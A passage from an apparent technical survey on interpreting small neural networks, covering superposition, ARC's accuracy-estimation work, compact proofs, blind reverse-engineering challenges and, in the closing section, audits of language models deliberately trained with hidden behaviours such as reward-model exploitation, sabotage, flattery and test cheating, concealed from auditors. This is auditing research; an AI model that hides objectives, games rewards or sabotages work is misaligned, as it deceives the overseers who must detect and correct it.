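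Researchers have disagreed about that last point even in very small networks, in a series of papers that Shi and colleagues follow. Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. They concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and others (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the network's input and output, and the advantage vanished when they removed the mixing.

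Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it learned to share neurons among features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. They could also describe the weights with three numbers and get a loss within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's.

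So they understood a network with a lot of superposition quite well, partly because they had chosen the 100 features themselves. In a language model, researchers have to discover the features before they can work out how neurons share them, and superposition hides the features. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of superposition on readability from the effect of not knowing the features in advance.

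### Small networks that resist reading

Small networks can be hard to interpret even on simple tasks, which suggests that spare capacity isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a set of informal research notes, describes a well-known example. The company's interpretability team tried to explain networks that classify MNIST digits, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and expected this to be easier than explaining a language model. A network without a hidden layer was fairly straightforward, since each pixel counts for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons looked inscrutable, and the team eventually gave up and moved on to language models.

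They had partial success with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. Many of the features they found could be interpreted as templates for particular ways of drawing a digit, and a feature for "0" raised the score for "0", as it should. But they couldn't show that these were the network's real features instead of clusters of similar images. They had hoped the reconstruction error would level off abruptly at some number of features, which would suggest they had found them all, but it didn't. Getting the error low took either about as many features as images in the dataset or many active features per image.

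The team named superposition as one possible cause, and added that small models might be "pathological in some way" and lack crisp abstractions. Superposition is more plausible than the networks' small size suggests. An image shows only one digit, so only one or a few templates are on at a time, and such features can be superimposed with little interference. A layer of 16 neurons that stores dozens of templates would be under considerable pressure to superimpose them. The failure therefore doesn't refute the capacity explanation, but it does show that a small network that is simple to train can still be unreadable. The same notes include a request for toy models that resemble part of a language model and demonstrably don't use superposition, in order to produce alternatives to the hypothesis. The next section discusses a network with only 432 parameters that also resists explanation.

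In the modular arithmetic work, the Clock formula fitted the networks trained with dropout less well. Superposition is an unlikely reason here too, because Bereska and colleagues found on a different task that dropout reduces the effective number of features by up to half. With multiplication, the difficulty was in choosing the transform, which has nothing to do with superposition.

Spare capacity seems to make a network easier to read, but it doesn't guarantee it. Weight-sparse transformers, covered in a later section, are a more direct test of the idea because most of their weights are zero and their components have less opportunity to share.

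### Estimating the pressure on a toy network

A reader can often roughly estimate a network's spare capacity from the paper by comparing the number of features in the proposed explanation with the number of dimensions at the narrowest place the information has to pass through. That place may be the residual stream, the MLP or a single attention head (32 dimensions in the modular addition network). If the explanation leaves much of the network's behaviour unaccounted for, or the network has also learned other tasks, the true number of features is higher.

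How often each feature is on also matters. Ten features that are on for every input need about ten dimensions, because in fewer they would always interfere with each other. Features in modular addition are almost always on, since the cosine of a number's angle is never exactly zero and the sine is zero only for the number 0. Bereska and colleagues took transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, some trained and some compiled from a human-written program, and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The networks needed about 12 dimensions for reversing and 10 for sorting. Below that, performance fell and then collapsed, and no network held more effective features than it had dimensions. The researchers think this happened because the features of these tasks are not sparse. Making a toy network narrower is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make it a good model of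 superposition in language models.

A feature that represents one memorized training pair is active only for that pair, which makes it extremely easy to superimpose. Bereska and colleagues measured the effective number of features in a network learning addition modulo 53 and found that it dropped sharply when the network generalized. They interpret the drop as the network replacing many superposed, memorized answers with a compact rule. A toy network with plenty of room for its final algorithm may therefore have relied on superposition earlier in training, and an analysis of the final network would not reveal this.

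If the paper identifies the feature directions, the reader can calculate how much they overlap. A failed search for a feature is less informative, because the linear probes that researchers commonly use could miss a feature that the network stores and uses. Shi and colleagues consider two on-off features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either.

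The most reliable check is to retrain the network at several widths. If a wider network represents more features, the original lacked the capacity to represent them all. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features it learned. Modular addition networks show no sign of such a limit. At the same width, the number of frequencies they learned varied with the random starting weights, so something other than width determined it.

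## Check how much of the small network has been explained

Researchers can leave part of a network unexplained even when the task is simple and the network has capacity to spare. The Clock formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores of Nanda and colleagues' main network. Whether the other 5% matters depends on what the explanation is for. A demanding test of an explanation is whether someone could use it to work out how often the network is right without running the network on examples. So far, explanations have passed this test only for very small networks.

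### Explanations that predict accuracy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, uses this test for a set of tiny networks it released in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is deduced from the weights instead of measured on samples. The estimate can be crude, such as 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten answers.

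A researcher at ARC admits that the organization has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but offers the rule that you should never assume the behaviour you haven't examined resembles the behaviour you have. If you check 1,000 of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors, sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimate starts at 50%, because there is a reason to expect half, and corrects only for the numbers you checked, which raises it by about two millionths of a percentage point.

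The more practical of ARC's two ways to grade an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network, made by retraining it or adding noise to its weights.

The other is surprise accounting, which asks how much of a coincidence the network's performance still is once you have the explanation. It counts in bits, where a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ costs n bits:

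total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation measures how surprising its observations are, counting only those that did not have to be true. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit's two halves feed a final OR gate, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

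| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| So do the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so 256 TRUEs in a row have a surprise of 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The matching NOT gates explain little of this by themselves. Together with the AND and OR gates, they make the bottom half of the network the exact negation of the top half, so an OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

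ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. If training had picked out one network in a thousand, the limit would be about 10 bits. By this definition, a lookup table is a good explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

### A network with 10 parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and carry a few hidden neurons forward:

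h(new) = ReLU(W h(old) + U x),

where x is the next number, and W and U are weight matrices. A third matrix turns the final h into one score per position. The numbers come from a standard bell curve.

The smallest network has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y, so it only has to point to the smaller one. It errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC derived that figure from the weights as follows:

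1. Standardize the weights. Scaling a hidden neuron up or down, and adjusting the weights that read from it to compensate, leaves the output unchanged. After this step the two input weights are +1 and −1.
2. Find the linear regions. Each neuron is either on or off, and as long as that doesn't change, the difference between the two scores has the form px − qy, with p and q positive. There are six such regions, which are wedges meeting at the origin of the x–y plane. For each sign of x, there is one wedge where only the first neuron ends up on, one where only the second does, and one where both do.
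3. Compare p and q in each region. The four wedges with a single active neuron lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to show that the network is always right there. The other two wedges contain the line. In them, p and q agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.
4. Work out the error rate. The network errs only when the point (x, y) falls between the line x = y and the line px = qy. These lines are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart, on both sides of the origin. Points are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the chance of an error is (2/4,096)/2π, or about 1 in 12,900.

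A pair such as 1 and 1.0002 could fall in the gap. The derivation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), compared p and q in four regions (4 bits) and found them nearly equal in two more (22 bits). The calculation was essentially exact, so almost no surprise remained. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal. It also wrote down a network of the same shape that makes no errors. One of its neurons ends with y − x and the other with x − y, with negative values replaced by zero, and the network's answer depends on which neuron is nonzero.

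### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network, with four hidden neurons and three inputs, has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC decided that a full list of its regions required too much computation to count as a good explanation, so it used approximate symmetries among the weights to check fewer of them. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one. It also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

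Checking region by region stops working as networks get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A recurrent network that reads ten numbers is effectively ten layers deep, and with 16 hidden neurons it has 160 places where a neuron can be on or off, compared with four in the smallest network. Only some of the combinations can occur, but there are still far too many to check. Each check also adds to the surprise. If the 432 weights of such a network are 32-bit numbers, they contain 13,824 bits, so training can't have optimized more than that. An explanation with 14,000 one-bit checks would be worse than listing the weights.

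This network, with 432 parameters and 95.3% accuracy, is the one that ARC has worked on hard and failed to understand fully. It did find out what some of the neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4 are almost independent of the others and approximately follow these rules:

- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative:

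| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Neuron 7 then measures how far the newest number falls short of this running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 with one that leaves out the number before that. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then becomes the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 99% accurate network, but it has 22 hidden neurons, six more than the trained one.

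Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its handmade design. It also hadn't worked out how the small errors in its approximations add up. Without that, the findings don't give an estimate of the accuracy, so the explanation is incomplete by ARC's standard. Many interpretability papers would probably have presented the running maximum as a success.

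ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Sampling is hard to match because the network takes so little compute to run. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million multiplications and give the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. Outside researchers have since described more of the neurons' behaviour, but nobody seems to have published a solution by early October 2026.

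ARC's progress has been on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs. The method updates a summary of the activations' distribution layer by layer (their averages, how they vary together, and further terms for departures from a bell curve). For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

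The method depends on the network being wide compared with its depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error shrinks like a power of L/n, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. That ratio is 1/64 in their main experiment. The formula is not meant for recurrent networks, but counting each step as a layer, ten steps with 16 neurons would give a ratio of about 0.6, so adding terms would help much less. ARC says its methods break down as depth grows, and it has opened a public contest to improve them. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, the contest also uses randomly initialized networks.

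Trained networks are harder in a different way, because training adds structure that a default guess about random weights will miss. The ARC researcher quoted above writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

### Proofs of accuracy

An explanation can also support a guarantee about a model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

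The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so if the numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of a minimum accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume the worst case. They measured the length of a proof by how much computation its program needs, and compared 102 proof strategies.

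| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million sequences | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Separate the attention, the copying and the direct path from input to output, and check only sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also group small numbers together and bound some parts separately | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also replace the attention and direct-path matrices with simpler approximations | 61.0% | 2²¹ |

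The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The next proof reduces the computation by only another factor of 16, but its guarantee drops to 70%. Proofs that used more of the explanation tended to be shorter, and guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. In the explanation, the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, so a single dominant pattern describes the attention matrix. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter when that pattern was stronger relative to the rest of the matrix.

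The main obstacle, even in a network with a single layer, was the leftover noise. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to each one has only a small error. But a proof has to allow for those errors combining in the worst possible way, which made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guarantee worthless.

ARC, which funded the work, concluded that proofs are too strict for large neural networks, because they must cover every possible interaction between parts, including those incidental to the behaviour. It prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that the unexplained parts have no special structure until somebody points some out. ARC's heuristic analysis of the same network estimated its accuracy much more closely than the proofs did, but a later discovery can overturn a heuristic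 conclusion. The guarantees are therefore low partly because proofs are so strict, and a bound of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of the network is unexplained.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to grade explanations found by any other method. Such proofs have also played a part in the dispute over how networks multiply group elements, which a later section covers. But a bound mainly tests what an explanation implies about performance, and more than one explanation may score well.

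### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a small network that pass the field's usual tests. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic in many ways, such as "either is true, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

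The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 536 labellings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms had matches that met this test, 159 in total.

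Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Networks had fewer explanations when trained on up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because they had less spare capacity for each gate.

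These counts probably exaggerate the problem for a case like modular addition. XOR has only four distinct inputs, with some noise added, so matching its yes-or-no answers is fairly easy. The modular addition network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 inputs. Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza because the two algorithms predict different scores for the same correct answer. Evidence from the weights rules out even more alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that toy results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should explain why.

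If an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it, several can be equally useful. The choice between them matters more if the goal is to learn which algorithm the network uses, for instance to judge whether a language model uses the same one.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to answer that question directly. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test for two networks, A and B, doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm:

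1. Make a variant of A by changing components that play no part in the behaviour. The variant should still use A's algorithm.
2. Check whether A's internal representations are closer to the variant's than to B's, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat many times.

If A and B use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0. If it is closer in 190 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1.

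They calibrated the test on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01.

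Sun and Toneva also applied the test to pretrained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. The test scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B.

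That would be a useful shortcut, but it would save more work for someone interpreting the small model than for someone studying the large one. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva needed to know which components of each model lie outside its circuit, and they took this information from the earlier studies. Somebody therefore has to find a circuit in the large model first, and as Méloux and colleagues showed, there may be many to choose from. The small model was also a pretrained language model from the same family, trained on the same kind of text, so the result provides little evidence about whether a toy network could stand in for a language model.

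## Check whether the answer was known beforehand: blind reverse-engineering tests

The researchers who produced the explanations in the previous sections all knew what the network was supposed to do. The task was also public for the 432-parameter AlgZoo network that ARC failed to explain. Nobody has that knowledge for most of what a language model does, so it matters how much the success with toy networks depended on it.

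Knowing the rule helps analysts choose a tool, as it did with modular addition, and recognize when they have finished. It also lets them pick a task that they expect to have a neat solution. A blind test removes these advantages. One person chooses a rule, trains a network on it and hands over the weights. Someone else explains the network, and the first person checks the answer. The rule has to be hard to guess from the outputs, though. Anyone who ran the modular addition network on a few dozen inputs could work out what it does without looking inside.

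### An image classifier with a secret rule

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two such tests in February 2023. He explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted to see whether the field's methods work on problems the analysts had not picked. For the first test, he used a secret rule to label about half of the MNIST digit images 1 and the rest 0, then trained a small image network on these labels. The network got 95.58% of the test images right. He released it with a few hints, including that the rule fits in one sentence and that a particular picture of a handwritten "1" might help.

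Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it in about 24 working hours. They started with the layer of 200 neurons just before the output and plotted the images along the two directions in which its activations varied most. The images formed a V, with those labelled 0 at the corner and those labelled 1 along the two arms. They then generated the inputs that most excite each neuron. Forty-eight neurons responded to shapes like the handwritten 1, 31 responded to its photographic negative, and the other 121 did nothing useful. The network outputs 1 if either group responds strongly, and 0 otherwise.

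Casper's rule was to measure how far each image is from the hint picture, adding up the differences pixel by pixel. Images at a small or large distance got a 1 and those in between got a 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had described the measure differently: multiply each pixel of the image by the matching pixel of the picture minus one half, and add up the results. If the picture is purely black and white, the two measures are equivalent. An image pixel with brightness p, between 0 and 1, adds 1 − p to the distance where the picture is white and p where it is black, so

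distance = number of white pixels in the picture − 2 × summed product.

Their rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of the images.

To check the mechanism, they set the neurons for the negative image to zero, but the network then labelled almost everything 1, because zero is not the resting value of those neurons. Setting them to their lowest observed values worked better. Ablating either group this way cut accuracy to 50% on the images that group was supposed to detect and barely changed it on the others.

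They then used causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by making every replacement that the hypothesis says should be harmless:

1. State which differences between inputs matter to each part of the network, and which do not.
2. For each part, replace its activation with the activation from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.
3. Make all these replacements at once and count how many outputs stay the same.

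In this case, the useless neurons could take their values from a random image. A neuron that should be silent could take its value from any other image on which it should be silent, while one that should respond could take its value only from an image with a similar distance score. With all 200 neurons scrambled this way, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same, as long as the scores differed by no more than about 1%.

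That is strong evidence, because a mistake in sorting the neurons or the images would have changed many labels. But passing the test is weaker evidence when the hypothesis allows fewer replacements. The hypothesis that every difference matters allows none, so it always passes.

Casper counted the result as a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but the test was not completely blind, because the hint gave away the picture at the centre of the rule. Casper regrets including the hint, since it let one person find the rule just by playing with the model. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. They found the 1-shaped neurons first, and only then checked where the hint picture fell on their plot, which was at the far end of one arm.

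### A formula that nobody recovered

For the second test, Casper trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, using code that Nanda had written for modular addition. Each pair (x, y) had the label 0 or 1, and the network saw half of the pairs during training. Casper published a picture of all the correct labels, so the challenge was to find the program that produced them. That program starts with a score z of zero and changes it in four steps:

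1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
4. Add 5.5 if y is less than 133 − x and z is below −3.

The label is 0 if z ends up negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 16, the third step contributes −5, since 16^1.5 is 64 and the remainder is 0.

| y | z after three steps | z after four steps | Label |
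|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 40 | −4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

In the neighbouring row, x = 17, the remainder is instead 6, and the pair with y = 90 gets a 1. In a grid of the labels with a row for each x, the third step produces irregular horizontal stripes and the other steps produce curved boundaries.

The trained network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly (99.7% of the training pairs and 97.5% of the rest). Heimersheim and Hobbhahn again needed about 24 working hours for the main result. They first froze the attention, replacing each head's attention weights with their averages over all pairs. The network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly, so they analysed this simpler version.

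With frozen attention, the residual stream at the last position is the sum of a vector that depends on x and a vector that depends on y. Two directions in it nearly determine the label. Along each direction, the stream's value is f(x) + g(y), and the network outputs 1 if both values are above their thresholds. The MLP mostly combines these two conditions. The f and g for the two directions are four lists of numbers that together reproduce 91.5% of the original network's labels.

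They also applied causal scrubbing to the original network, with its attention intact. Replacing the other 126 directions with values from random pairs left 97.1% of the labels unchanged. They then swapped values that lay on the same side of a threshold, and swapped one value freely wherever the other already ruled out a 1. With all these replacements, about 94% of the labels stayed the same. Most of the changes came from treating each condition as yes or no and from ignoring a third direction.

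They never found the formula. They argued that nobody could recover it from the weights, because the network had not learned it and had only stored a compressed copy of the shapes on the grid. Casper agreed that the network seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby ones. He declared the challenge solved, with a caveat, and took the result as support for his wider criticism of toy research.

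The asterisk reflects the two kinds of ground truth. Casper had asked for the rule behind the labels, but the solvers explained what the network does, which is different. The embedding is a lookup table, so the network never has to calculate x^1.5 or its remainder, and the stored numbers show no sign of the program that generated the labels. The modular addition network's embedding is also a list of stored numbers, but they trace out waves that anyone looking for circles will recognize.

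### A rival account of the same network

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* concludes instead that the network contains a coherent algorithm that works row by row. Under Casper's formula, each row of the grid is all 0, all 1, or changes label once or twice, starting from either label, which gives six possible patterns. The pattern for x and the values of y where the label changes are enough to label any pair. For x = 16, the label changes between y = 1 and y = 2 and again between y = 48 and y = 49.

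On this account, most of the important neurons fall into four types, according to whether they push the output towards 1 across the whole row, towards 1 on the right, towards 0 on the left or towards 0 on the right. The pattern for x = 16 appears because a strong push towards 0 at each end overrides a weak push towards 1 across the whole row. The author kept one neuron of each type from the 1,024 in the MLP, removed the rest, and found that the sum of these four neurons' contributions matched the network's output for 98.7% of pairs.

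The attention also mattered more than the solvers had thought. With all eight heads frozen, the network's output matched the original's on 92.9% of pairs. Leaving one particular head unfrozen raised this to 97.1%, and leaving two unfrozen raised it to 98.9%. After the attention layer, a linear readout could recover x perfectly but y only 78% of the time. The author suspects that the network misplaces the label changes because it passes on y imprecisely.

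This analysis was not blind, because Casper had already published the formula, and the author drew its three boundary curves on the plots and used them to sort the rows. The author also deliberately chose the four neurons from about 45 billion possible sets of four among 1,024. The 98.7% result shows that these four neurons carry nearly all the information needed for the output, but the claim that they follow the row rules rests on a judgement from plots, and in several plots the boundaries overshoot. The author also built a transformer by hand that implements a similar algorithm and matches the formula perfectly. This shows that such a network can implement the algorithm, but the author acknowledges that training may have found something else.

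The two accounts have a lot in common. Within a row, f(x) is fixed, so the solvers' first condition holds for every y with a large enough g(y). If g rises steadily with y, the condition holds for every y past some cutoff, which is a row rule. Both accounts also describe a table. One uses four lists of about 113 numbers, and the other uses a pattern with up to two cutoffs for each of 113 rows. In the discussion below the post, the author suggested that the network may use the row patterns and find the cutoffs by interpolation. The remaining dispute is whether the cutoffs follow curves that the rows share, or whether the network learned each one separately from nearby training pairs.

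Causal scrubbing of the solvers' account cannot settle this, because two accounts that draw nearly the same distinctions can both pass. The author did not scrub the row account. Scrubbing it with equally permissive replacements would at least make the comparison fair. A more direct experiment would be to train a new network while withholding all but a handful of pairs from some rows. If the network has learned the shared curves, it should change labels in the right place in those rows. If it interpolates, the change should fall somewhere between the nearest training pairs with different labels.

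The author proposes training the existing network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether the lists of numbers become smoother. That would be easier, but it would only show what further training produces, and the modular addition network changed its method during training.

### A network that somebody designed

*Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which there was certainly a program to find, because staff at the trading firm Jane Street set the network's weights by hand. The firm published the weights without saying what the network computes, and the puzzle was to work that out. The network outputs 0 for almost every text.

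The solver whose attempt the firm describes, a university student named Alex, noticed at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so nobody had trained this network. He decoded the last two layers quickly. They compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones, using three neurons for each comparison. If v is the computed number and t the stored one, the network calculates

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1),

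which is 1 if v equals t and 0 for any other whole number. Adding up the 16 results and subtracting 15 leaves 1 only if every number matches.

The rest of the network was much harder. Alex converted it into a system of equations for a solver program and merged neurons that only copied a value, which reduced it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The solver still did not finish. After several more days, he reasoned that a puzzle-maker would want a function that is hard to run backwards, such as a hash function, which turns a text into a scrambled fingerprint. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which fits the rounds that many hash functions use. He compared the network's internal values with the output of common hash functions, and they matched MD5. The answer was a pair of English words whose MD5 hash equals the stored numbers, and he eventually found it by trying word combinations.

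So his breakthrough came from guessing what the designer intended. Once he had a hypothesis, the detailed reverse-engineering went well. He matched ranges of neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced a bug that appeared for texts longer than 32 characters, which Jane Street had not known about.

Another solver's write-up, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), shows that the puzzle could be solved while understanding little of the network. The solver read the stored hash from the second-to-last of 2,721 layers and tried likely phrases, without using the earlier layers. The first phrase on the list, "bitter lesson", was correct, so it is doubtful that the attempt was blind.

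Designed networks like this are useful for testing tools because the intended algorithm is known. But they are easier to reverse-engineer than trained networks. This one certainly contains a program, its weights are exact, and in about 1,500 of its layers 80% of the neurons only copy a value forward. Training guarantees none of these properties, and Casper's transformer may not contain a short program at all. Trained networks also have no designer whose intentions an analyst could guess.

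### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Blind tests on language models divide the work in a similar way. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know the behaviour try to find it. The auditors only have to identify the behaviour, which is much less demanding than explaining the mechanism behind it.

Marks and others ran the best-known early blind test in 2025. They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers, and trained it not to reveal this. Three of four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had several techniques available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits sparse autoencoder features with helping them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four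 teams, and a human team cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer.

Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person and an agent working together identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so this was a fairly easy case.

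AuditBench is a larger and harder test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

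| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the chat, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, a model that opposes AI regulation. The agent found this opposition in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, but in 15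 with the text completion tool.

Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence poorly. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better agent might get more out of the same tools, so these results don't show that the internal evidence is useless.

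Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, come closest to Casper's second test. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden decision tree that uses between one and four of ten listed properties. An AI agent saw ten decisions, in some conditions with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the models had no training in explaining themselves, these were the average accuracies:

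| Information beyond the ten decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |

Gradients measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly, so they point to the properties that affect the decision. Some of the other tools mostly showed which property the model was reading, whether or not it affected the decision. When the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking them worked best, at 81.8%.

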